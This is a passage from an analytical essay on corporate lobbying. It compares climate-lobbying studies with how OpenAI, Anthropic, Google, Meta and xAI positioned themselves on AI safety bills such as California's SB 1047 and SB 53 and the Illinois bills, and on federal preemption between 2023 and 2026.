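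Stock prices gave the theory some independent support. After the House passed the bill, manufacturers' shares did worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority did better. Investors apparently thought some companies would gain from a law that raised everyone's costs.

Kennard measures a company's position partly by its public endorsements, which is a weakness. A company counts as a supporter even if it endorsed the bill because something worse looked likely, or endorsed it publicly while lobbying to weaken it. Strategic accommodation probably can't explain the whole result, though, because the bill had the same chance of passing for every company, yet those with exposed competitors were more likely to support it.

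The study also can't separate greed from conviction, since an executive may have both motives. Its location data are rough because a company's headquarters may be far from its factories. Kennard checked for this problem and found similar results, but describes them as correlations that should be interpreted with caution.

### What companies say and how they lobby

In the May 2026 version of their study, Leippold and colleagues tried to measure lobbying without relying on what companies say. They collected 288,596 federal lobbying reports filed by 4,036 US-listed companies between 2001 and 2025 and found that about 10% dealt with climate. Companies must disclose what they lobbied on and how much they spent, but they don't have to say which side they were on.

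Leippold and colleagues used political donations to infer whether a company lobbied for or against climate action. They counted its climate lobbying as opposed if its executives had given at least 75% of their donations over three years to Republicans, and as supportive if at least 75% had gone to Democrats. They used the lobbyists' donations when the executives had no clear leaning. Companies that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate action and $195,000 a year for it.

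These estimates fit well with what each company had at stake. Companies with carbon emissions one standard deviation higher relative to their size spent more against climate action, by 42% of the average. Companies with a share of green patents one standard deviation higher spent more in favor, by 108% of the average. Among electricity producers, those that burned more coal spent more against climate action, and those with more nuclear power spent more for it. Producers with more renewable power did not spend more in favor, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

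To check their method, Leippold and colleagues compared it with three other ways of identifying a company's side. CDP, a nonprofit backed by investors, asks companies about their positions on climate legislation. InfluenceMap, which tracks lobbying, grades companies using public evidence such as their comments to regulators. Leippold and colleagues also had a language model classify the wording of the lobbying reports themselves. The three checks agreed with the donation measure about which companies leaned which way, but the totals they produced are very different:

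| Source of the company's position | Opposed | Supportive | Opposed, as a share of clear positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own answers to CDP, by company and year | 112 | 1,073 | 9% |
| Wording of climate lobbying reports | 4% of reports | 20% of reports | 17% |
| InfluenceMap grades, by company | 132 | 165 | 44% |
| Donations, by climate lobbying report | 8,710 | 8,039 | 52% |

Companies rarely describe themselves as opposed, but outsiders often infer that they are. Some of the gap must come from which companies are included, since answering CDP is voluntary and ExxonMobil has declined since 2018. The rows also count different things. But the wording measure and the donation measure both draw on the same kind of document, lobbying reports, and in the wording too, companies were more willing to describe support than opposition. More than three quarters of the reports took no clear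 side.

The gap therefore suggests that public support for a climate rule is weaker evidence of a company's real position than public opposition, because companies that oppose a rule often prefer not to say so. The gap doesn't show how many individual companies say one thing and lobby for another. Leippold and colleagues claimed more in the abstract of their August 2024 version, where they wrote that companies had recently tried to camouflage their climate lobbying. The abstract of the 2026 version leaves that claim out, so relying on it would be unwise.

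The donation measure can also get a company's side wrong. In Leippold and colleagues' examples, ExxonMobil's executives had given 97% of their donations since 2010 to Republicans, while GM's had given 78% to Democrats. If GM's executives kept to that pattern in the years before 2025, the method would count GM's campaign against California's waiver as lobbying for climate action. It would also count ExxonMobil as opposed to climate action even if the company lobbied hard for a carbon tax. The method assigns each company one side per year, so it can't detect when a company supports one climate rule and fights another.

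Climate lobbying on both sides peaked between 2008 and 2010, when Congress was considering cap-and-trade, and again in 2022 under Biden. It was lowest during Trump's first term, when new climate laws were unlikely. Companies evidently spend money promoting a position mainly when a rule might pass.

Share prices fell when companies disclosed lobbying against climate action. Leippold and colleagues think this is because the lobbying shows investors how much a company expects to lose from stricter rules. Executives know their compliance costs better than outsiders do, and a company has little reason to spend money fighting a rule that would cost it nothing. Lobbying against a rule is therefore fairly good evidence that the company expects the rule to be expensive.

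## Different AI companies facing the same proposals

Researchers studying climate lobbying had to infer which side most companies were on, but the largest AI developers have often stated their positions in signed letters about the same bill. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, all took positions on California's SB 1047. They faced the same legislature and governor, so most of the differences between their positions must come from the companies. However, the legislature amended the bill heavily in mid-August, after Google and Meta had sent their letters, which complicates the comparison.

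### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The version that the California Legislature passed in August covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire auditors, report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance. The bill would also have barred them from punishing employees for reporting serious risks to the authorities. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

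Fines would have depended on the cost of training. If a developer had spent $200 million on computing power, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost it up to $20 million, and a later one up to $60 million. The state could also have sued for damages. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how good its safety protocol was and whether competitors had better ones.

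### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2024) publicly opposed the bill on 21 August, a week before the Assembly passed it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that OpenAI shared the goal of safe frontier models but thought the federal government should set the rules for them. He argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

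Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the rules but not to what the protocols, audits or incident reports would contain. On the prediction that engineers would leave, Wiener had already told startup founders that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law also predicted an exodus, and that it never happened.

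A company that opposes a state rule may sincerely prefer a federal one, and one way to check is to look at which federal rules it supports. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. By his description, they would give congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to AI research resources and teach people about AI. None of these measures resembles a duty to withhold a dangerous model. SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so passing it would not have stopped Congress from writing something better. Kwon's letter was therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid state rules on frontier models, but weak evidence that it wanted binding federal ones. Seven months later the company asked the White House for preemption, and in 2026 it did ask for binding federal rules.

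Anthropic took longer to reach a position, and its reasoning is easier to follow. In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. Its main request was to replace "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could step in only if one was imminent or if a company had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a company whose poor plan had contributed to it would share the liability.

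The legislature accepted some of these requests, as a comparison of the July letter with the final bill shows.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| No new Frontier Model Division | No division, but another agency got some of its powers |
| Much less enforcement before harm occurs | Less, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Quality of the safety plan counts in judging reasonable care | Included |
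| No rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Kept |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |
| No catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection for employees only | Some contractors also protected |

On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own version, and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Amodei added that the company was not certain of this. He listed the remaining problems and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. "Leaning in favor" describes the letter more accurately than "endorsement", as some people have since called it.

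Broockman's warning about groups that withhold support to win concessions clearly applies to the July letter, in which Anthropic offered its support in exchange for amendments, so its position may have been a bargaining tactic rather than a sincere one. But Anthropic had promised support only if it got every change, and it got roughly half. A company that wanted the bill to fail could have cited the missing half as a reason to oppose it. Anthropic's condition was also a list of changes that anyone could check against the bill's text, unlike DuPont's promise to act on "reputable evidence".

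The competitive motive is harder to dismiss. Anthropic said it had pioneered safety plans like those in the bill, and that its own plan had been a reasonable burden for a company able to train a covered model. A law that judged each developer partly by its competitors' plans could have made Anthropic's plan a standard for everyone else. But Anthropic also wrote in its letters that OpenAI and Google had similar plans. If having a plan made the bill attractive, those two companies should also have warmed to it, and they did not.

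In their letters of 21 August, Amodei and Kwon also disagreed about the prospects for federal action, a question that has little to do with compliance costs. Amodei agreed that Washington might in theory be the best place to handle catastrophic risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, since he thought serious misuse could be possible within one to three years. Kwon cited federal agreements, voluntary commitments and pending bills as signs of progress. More than two years later, Congress still has not passed a law regulating frontier AI, so Amodei's forecast about Congress was better.

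### Google, Meta and Musk

Google formally opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Google argued the safety rules would burden developers and stifle innovation, and that state oversight could fragment regulation. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google as warning that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint attributes much the same warning to Meta. The warning could have appeared in either company's letter, which is a reason not to infer much from it.

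Meta's more specific objections are more informative. Meta releases its Llama models openly, so anyone can download, run and modify them. In June 2024 its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required companies to meet testing standards that did not exist (the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Wiener answered that the bill did not ban open sourcing.

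Both had a point. The shutdown requirement in the final text covered only the copies a developer controlled, which protected companies like Meta from an impossible duty. But developers also had to take reasonable care that modified copies, including many modified by other people, would not cause a catastrophe. That duty would have been riskier for Meta than for OpenAI, because OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused its model, while Meta could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

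Organizations with much less money than Meta shared this concern. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported the goal of responsible AI, but that the bill needed work to avoid harming the open-source community. Because they were not protecting Llama's market share, their letter makes it more likely that the objection about open release was real, whatever else Meta wanted.

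Musk surprised many people by supporting the bill. The Future of Life Institute reproduces his post on X, which called the bill "a tough call" but said California "should probably pass" it. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. Musk had also cofounded OpenAI and later become its competitor, and a rule that slowed the leading companies might have helped xAI catch up. But xAI was planning models large enough for the bill to cover, and he posted two days before the Assembly vote, when the governor's decision was still very uncertain. These facts make his post stronger evidence than most endorsements of AI legislation, though an owner's post doesn't commit the company to anything.

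### Employees, trade groups and the veto

A company's official position can hide internal disagreement. On 9 September, after the bill had passed, current and former employees of leading AI firms published a letter backing it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Employees who publicly contradict their employer take a personal risk, so their signatures are evidence of what they believe. They are weaker evidence of what most of their colleagues believe, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

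The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft hardly mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters, although former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and other insiders had been asking for such protections. Anthropic did object, writing that the language could encourage spurious complaints that leak trade secrets. This was an unflattering objection for a safety-minded company to put in writing, which makes it more credible that the July letter listed what Anthropic really disliked.

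Trade groups were blunter than individual companies. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto, called the customer checks "industry-killing", and said there was "no fixing this bill". A company that registers as "opposed unless amended" can still benefit when an association says no compromise is possible.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but not because he agreed with OpenAI that regulation of frontier models should be left to the federal government. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models and ignored whether people were using a model for anything risky. Because the bill never became law, nobody can check whether Anthropic or xAI would have complied with it more willingly than OpenAI, Google or Meta.

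### Which characteristic predicts a company's position?

The obvious explanations each account for part of the pattern.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Size in 2024 | Released its main models openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Startup | No |
| Anthropic | Leaned in favor after amendments | Startup | No |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Giant | No |
| Meta | Serious concerns | Giant | Yes |
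| xAI | Musk in favor | Startup | Some |

Company size correctly predicts four of the five positions, since the two giants objected and two of the three startups were favorable. But the moat theory predicts the opposite pattern. More than 130 founders of much smaller startups also objected, signing a letter that warned the bill could "kill California tech", although few if any of them would have trained a model costing $100 million. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which funds many startups, told Wiener the bill would hinder innovation and investment.

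Meta's practice of releasing its models openly explains its objections to the bill, but openness is less useful for explaining which side each company took. Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill, even though they sold access to closed models. The companies' broader business models don't explain the split any better, because OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly the same one and disagreed about the bill.

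Meta differs from the other companies in its stated beliefs about the danger of AI, but those beliefs do not distinguish the others from one another. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, unlike Kwon, believed that Congress would be too slow, but explaining his position by that belief comes close to restating the position.

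With only five companies, a characteristic may also fit by luck. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so a characteristic shared by a random two would match Anthropic and xAI one time in ten. An observer who tried four unrelated characteristics of this kind would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one that fit perfectly. This is a good reason to look at later proposals before settling on an explanation.

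The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic is the most useful part of the comparison because the two companies were so alike. Their different positions probably came from differences in their leaders or reputations. Anthropic's customers and recruits expect it to care about safety, so opposing a prominent safety bill would have damaged its reputation more than OpenAI's. Its leaders may also have believed what they wrote. Either explanation would lead us to expect the letter Anthropic sent, so we can't distinguish between them from SB 1047 alone.

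### The 2025 moratorium and the Massachusetts bill

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill, which President Trump backed, to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lobbied against the measure and that Amodei argued publicly that states should be able to set transparency and safety standards. It lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as supporting federal preemption that year and found no public position from xAI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure.

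Much of the evidence about Google, Meta and OpenAI comes from what they told the White House in March, before the moratorium reached Congress. They asked for national rules in place of state ones, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state laws without providing any national rules. A company could want national rules and still dislike the moratorium, so the March submissions are weaker evidence about the moratorium than about preemption in general.

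Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is fairly informative because the moratorium would have saved it money too, and it could easily have stayed silent, as xAI apparently did. The moat theory could still explain its choice if Anthropic expected state laws to burden its competitors more, but there were few state laws on catastrophic risk in 2025.

Companies often leave lobbying to trade groups. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier developers, in 2025, and trade groups with ties to Google and Meta urged the governor to veto it. The Future of Life Institute counts this as opposition by Meta. Meta probably did want a veto, but a trade group also speaks for members that disagree or don't care, so this is weaker evidence of Meta's position than a letter from the company would be.

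The companies next split over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from their models. SB 1047 would have required an outside audit once a year.

In 2024, Anthropic worried that poorly designed audits under SB 1047 would distract from safety. But in the letter raising that concern, Amodei also said that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. By 2026, Anthropic was proposing detailed rules for independent assessors. Because Amodei had named the condition and the rough date in advance, the change looks less opportunistic than it would otherwise.

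OpenAI's disagreement with Anthropic over Massachusetts is more surprising, since by 2026 OpenAI was telling states to require independent audits. The frequency of the audits may explain it, since a company can want one audit a year and object to three, especially if each takes months and delays a release. If so, "supports independent audits" described OpenAI's position too vaguely to predict its response to this bill.

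Across all three proposals, Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI and Google to accept state rules. Its position on one bill predicted its position on the next better than its size, business model or release policy did. This finding rests on only a handful of cases, and it may not hold for a bill that would really hurt Anthropic. As Wiener said at hearings on SB 1047, nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they will face.

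### What five companies proposed in 2026

By 2026 most of the large developers had published their own ideas for regulation. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three of them to existing agencies and organizations. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the first day to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, preferred a body like FINRA, which the financial industry funds to police its own brokers under federal supervision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

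OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted rules for only the most powerful models. Axios also noted that all three already have the lawyers and security teams that such rules would require. The moat argument applies to all three plans, so it can't explain why they differ.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five companies in November. The table gives its findings on three of the issues it examined.

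| Company | Before a release | Outside checks | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test a model and block it | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | Keep them unless a federal law is at least as strict as its proposal |
| OpenAI | A federal center tests models; silent on blocking them | Independent audits in every state law | Use them as a bridge to a national standard |
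| Google | Developers certify themselves to a new body | Annual audits by established firms | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft | A regulator licenses powerful models | Tied to licensing | Its president has criticized the current patchwork |
| Meta | No review before release | None mentioned | Not addressed |

The comparison depends on what each company chose to write about. Microsoft's row is based mostly on a 2023 paper, and the company's position may have changed since then. Silence on a proposal is weaker evidence of opposition than a refusal. OpenAI has not said that the government should be unable to stop a release, but it has avoided the question, which matters more to its business than any other. An observer who wants to know OpenAI's position would do well to ask the company directly.

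Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected review before release, warning that the United States could lose its lead if models were delayed "even by a month." He offered instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training was under way. This could give officials information earlier than a test of the finished model would, but no power to act on it.

This position is stronger than Meta's objection in 2024, when Sherman complained that standards for safety testing did not exist yet. A company with only that worry might have proposed ways to develop them. Zuckerberg's argument about delay would apply even if the tests were excellent. This suggests that missing standards were never Meta's only problem with SB 1047, although the company may have changed its mind as competition with China intensified.

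Google's plan is harder to classify. Its proposed body, FARO, would set standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, industry would fund FARO and hold some seats on its governing board, and a federal agency would supervise it. Industry funding would let FARO pay enough to attract technical specialists, which government agencies struggle to do.

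The danger is that the companies would end up supervising themselves. Pielemeier and colleagues report that auditors would at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with a weak process could pass. They also report that developers would certify their own models, which Google presents as an alternative to a discretionary government power to block them. Still, Google was proposing an institution that could later become stricter, whereas in 2024 it had mainly explained why California should not act. Hassabis's version would start with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition for selling a model.

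As written, Anthropic's proposal gives the government the most power over the company's own releases. It would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and any company can ask for a strict agency while Congress seems unlikely to create one. The proposal would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic kept supporting it when a similar bill was close to a vote.

### How companies try to influence policy

Letters and proposals are the visible part of lobbying. To learn about the rest, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* in January and February 2024, just as the fight over SB 1047 was beginning. They spoke with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and promised them anonymity. They deliberately excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed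 each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
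| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

Companies set the agenda by, for example, warning that regulation will hand victory to China or promoting their own voluntary policies as the model for a law. One interviewee said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had.

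Most of them feared that industry would get weak rules or none at all, which is nearly the opposite of the moat theory. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The other said that AI developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for them to want a moat, but that reason is weaker now.

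The interviews are better evidence of what worried informed outsiders in early 2024 than of how often companies used each method. An official may notice a private dinner more easily than a grant to a university, and company lobbyists might have given a different account. Tran and colleagues later tested the related idea that businesses gain control by flooding regulators with technical material, and found little support for it in public comments alone. This fits the interviews, in which only one person mentioned flooding.

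Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private. This claim matters most for interpreting the letters and is the hardest to check, because outsiders rarely learn what a lobbyist said in a meeting.

### Lobbying and election money

Spending records can help, but lobbying disclosures don't show which side a company took on AI, just as they didn't for climate. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry employing 85% of them. These figures show only how much attention companies gave to AI policy.

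Election spending reveals more, because a donor has to pick a side. Such spending was a minor concern when Wei and colleagues did their interviews. One interviewee cited Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy", which many officials took as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Within two years, the industry had started building much larger political organizations for the 2026 elections.

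Several of these are super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums for election advertising as long as they don't coordinate it with candidates. The amounts below are what the organizations or their donors announced near the start of the campaign, not the totals each group later spent.

| Organization | Whose money | Amount announced | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | More than $100 million | Lighter regulation |
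| Two committees set up by Meta | Meta itself | Tens of millions of dollars each | Lighter regulation |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic | Stronger safeguards |

Meta's political spending was consistent with its letters. It objected to SB 1047, favored preemption, rejected review before release and paid to elect candidates who would regulate lightly. An observer who took Meta's public position at face value would have been mostly right.

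Anthropic's donation also matches its words, and it rules out the possibility that the company wants to look responsible while hoping every bill fails. A company with that aim would be foolish to help elect people who might pass one. The donation doesn't rule out that Anthropic expects strict rules to hurt its competitors more than itself, because a company with that motive would gladly pay too. And $20 million is a small sum for a frontier developer, so a sincere company and one buying a good reputation could both afford it.

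OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Its president, Brockman, gave his own money to Leading the Future, so the donation is evidence of what one of the company's most powerful executives wants, and should not be counted as company spending. Chris Lehane, who signed OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules in September 2026, was also reportedly involved with Leading the Future in 2025. A national law with modest requirements could satisfy both OpenAI's request and Leading the Future's donors, who mostly object to a patchwork of state laws. But if OpenAI comes to support a strict bill that Leading the Future opposes, lawmakers will have to decide whether to give more weight to the company's letters or to its president's donation.

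## OpenAI's positions from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI asked Congress to license AI models in 2023, asked the White House to override state AI laws in 2025, and asked for mandatory national rules in 2026. Following one company over time can rule out some explanations for these changes, because a cause has to come before its effect. Comparing several companies' responses to one bill cannot explain such changes.

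### Licensing in Washington and the AI Act in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He said the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities worried him, Altman was reluctant to say. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he also called regulation "essential". Because Altman was describing an idea rather than endorsing a bill, the proposal committed OpenAI to very little.

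Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reported that the company had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act, citing evidence from freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict requirements for transparency and human oversight. In September 2022, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself. OpenAI also asked them to drop an amendment that would have classified systems as high risk if people could mistake their output for human work.

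The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out. It gave developers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI said it supported. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

The dates of the documents in Perrigo's report weaken it as evidence that OpenAI said one thing in public and the opposite in private. OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman's testimony. The latest document, a record of a meeting on 31 March 2023, describes OpenAI demonstrating ChatGPT's safety features. None of the documents shows the company fighting licensing in private while Altman was asking for it. Altman also criticized the AI Act openly in May 2023, telling reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he soon took that back.

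The two positions can also be consistent. A license for models above a high threshold need not have covered GPT-3, while the AI Act might have covered products that OpenAI was already selling. The rule Altman proposed would therefore have burdened the company less at the time than the one it opposed. Someone trying to predict how OpenAI would respond to real legislation would have learned more from the paper than from the testimony, because the paper dealt with a text that lawmakers were about to vote on.

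### From licensing to preemption

By March 2025 Donald Trump was president again and had ordered officials to write an AI plan. In its submission, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership in return. Meyer (2025) reports in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that companies that joined would get a single "front door" to the federal government and an easier path to government contracts. OpenAI now wanted the government to reward companies for cooperating, whereas in 2023 Altman had suggested that they should need the government's permission to release their strongest models.

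Other AI companies changed their positions too. Axios (2025) interviewed OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that week and described the top AI companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. When Altman returned to the Senate in May, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI was vaguer about the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the company supported a strong national approach and would "take direction from Congress" on how to get there. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) says the post strongly suggested that OpenAI favored the moratorium. That is probably right, but the wording would have let the company claim to have been on either side.

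The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, and OpenAI turned to California, where the legislature was debating SB 53. On 11 August, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Governor Newsom to count a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a framework like the EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. OpenAI was asking California to accept steps it had already taken or promised to take.

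The two options were not equally demanding. Lehane said the code's requirements resembled many of those California was considering, so accepting it might only have saved companies some duplicate paperwork. A federal agreement could have contained much less, and Lehane didn't say what it would need to include. His argument about expertise was better, because some tests need classified information that a state cannot get.

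Lehane also asked Newsom to exempt small developers. This counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to burden startups, at least in this letter, though the company could still have wanted an advantage over its larger rivals.

### Did OpenAI support SB 53?

In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53", but the record from 2025 is different. His August 2025 letter didn't mention the bill by name. The day after Newsom signed it, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI "did not endorse the bill", and GovTech lists the company among its "largest and most vocal opponents". Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, says in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that the company worked consistently to weaken the bill. Calvin is not neutral, since OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on it.

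OpenAI spoke more favorably of the bill after it became law. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the law a path toward harmonization with the federal government, "if implemented correctly".

OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 28 August 2026 to endorse SB 1119, a bill on children's use of chatbots. The subject line of that letter, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), ends with "SUPPORT". There is no sign that OpenAI similarly endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

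The claim that OpenAI supported the law is fair for 2026, when the company asked California to strengthen it and used it as a model for federal rules. The claim is misleading for 2025, when support could have helped the bill pass. "Opposed" is also a little stronger than the published letter justifies, because Lehane asked for another way to comply, not a veto. More accurately, OpenAI tried to limit its obligations under the bill, declined to endorse it, and accepted the law after it passed.

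OpenAI had accepted SB 53, but in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused it of breaking the law when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that proxy tests and its own experts supported its safety decision. Calvin replied that the company was treating a clear requirement as ambiguous (Fortune (2026)).

### Two bills in Illinois

The next test was SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land. The bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability if its AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety plan. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill had no way to enforce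 the safety plan requirement.

OpenAI backed the bill, saying its approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic came out against it in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported a rival bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. Two law professors who spoke to Munis were also critical. Anat Lior said the law does not usually excuse companies engaged in very dangerous activities just because they did not intend harm. Gabriel Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible".

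OpenAI's endorsement is good evidence that it wanted less liability. Companies have an obvious reason to want that, and a company that cared only about looking responsible would not have endorsed such an unpopular bill. The endorsement is weak evidence about how safe OpenAI thought its models were. A company that feared a catastrophe would value the protection more than one that thought a catastrophe impossible, but any company would accept it if the political risk were low.

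About a month later, in mid-May, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a very different Illinois bill that combined the transparency rules of California and New York with a requirement for outside audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously in late May and that Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Build American AI, an arm of the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund, supported it only after the vote.

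Calvin told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised, because he had expected OpenAI to accept the Illinois bill only if it did not require audits. His surprise is useful evidence because he had followed the company's state lobbying closely and had good reason to be pessimistic. Still, the audits would check only whether a company was following its own safety policies. Transformer interpreted the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that neither expected compliance to be difficult.

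OpenAI could support both bills without contradicting itself, because a company can accept audits and still want protection from lawsuits. Its position on liability changed more clearly on 2 June, when it published a plan for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It now wanted liability rules that did not provide "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. OpenAI could say that SB 3444 was not a blanket protection, since it excluded reckless conduct. But the company did not ask Congress for similar protection, although someone who had read only the April endorsement would have expected it to.

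### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls the strategy behind these endorsements "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws that together work as a national standard until Congress adopts one. He told Politico that some Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the open question was "what kind" of regulation.

Here the person who ran the strategy comes close to admitting strategic accommodation. Broockman needed archives to show the same of the doctors and business groups that endorsed Medicare. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, also describes reverse federalism as a backup that OpenAI adopted when the Trump administration was struggling to preempt state laws in late 2025.

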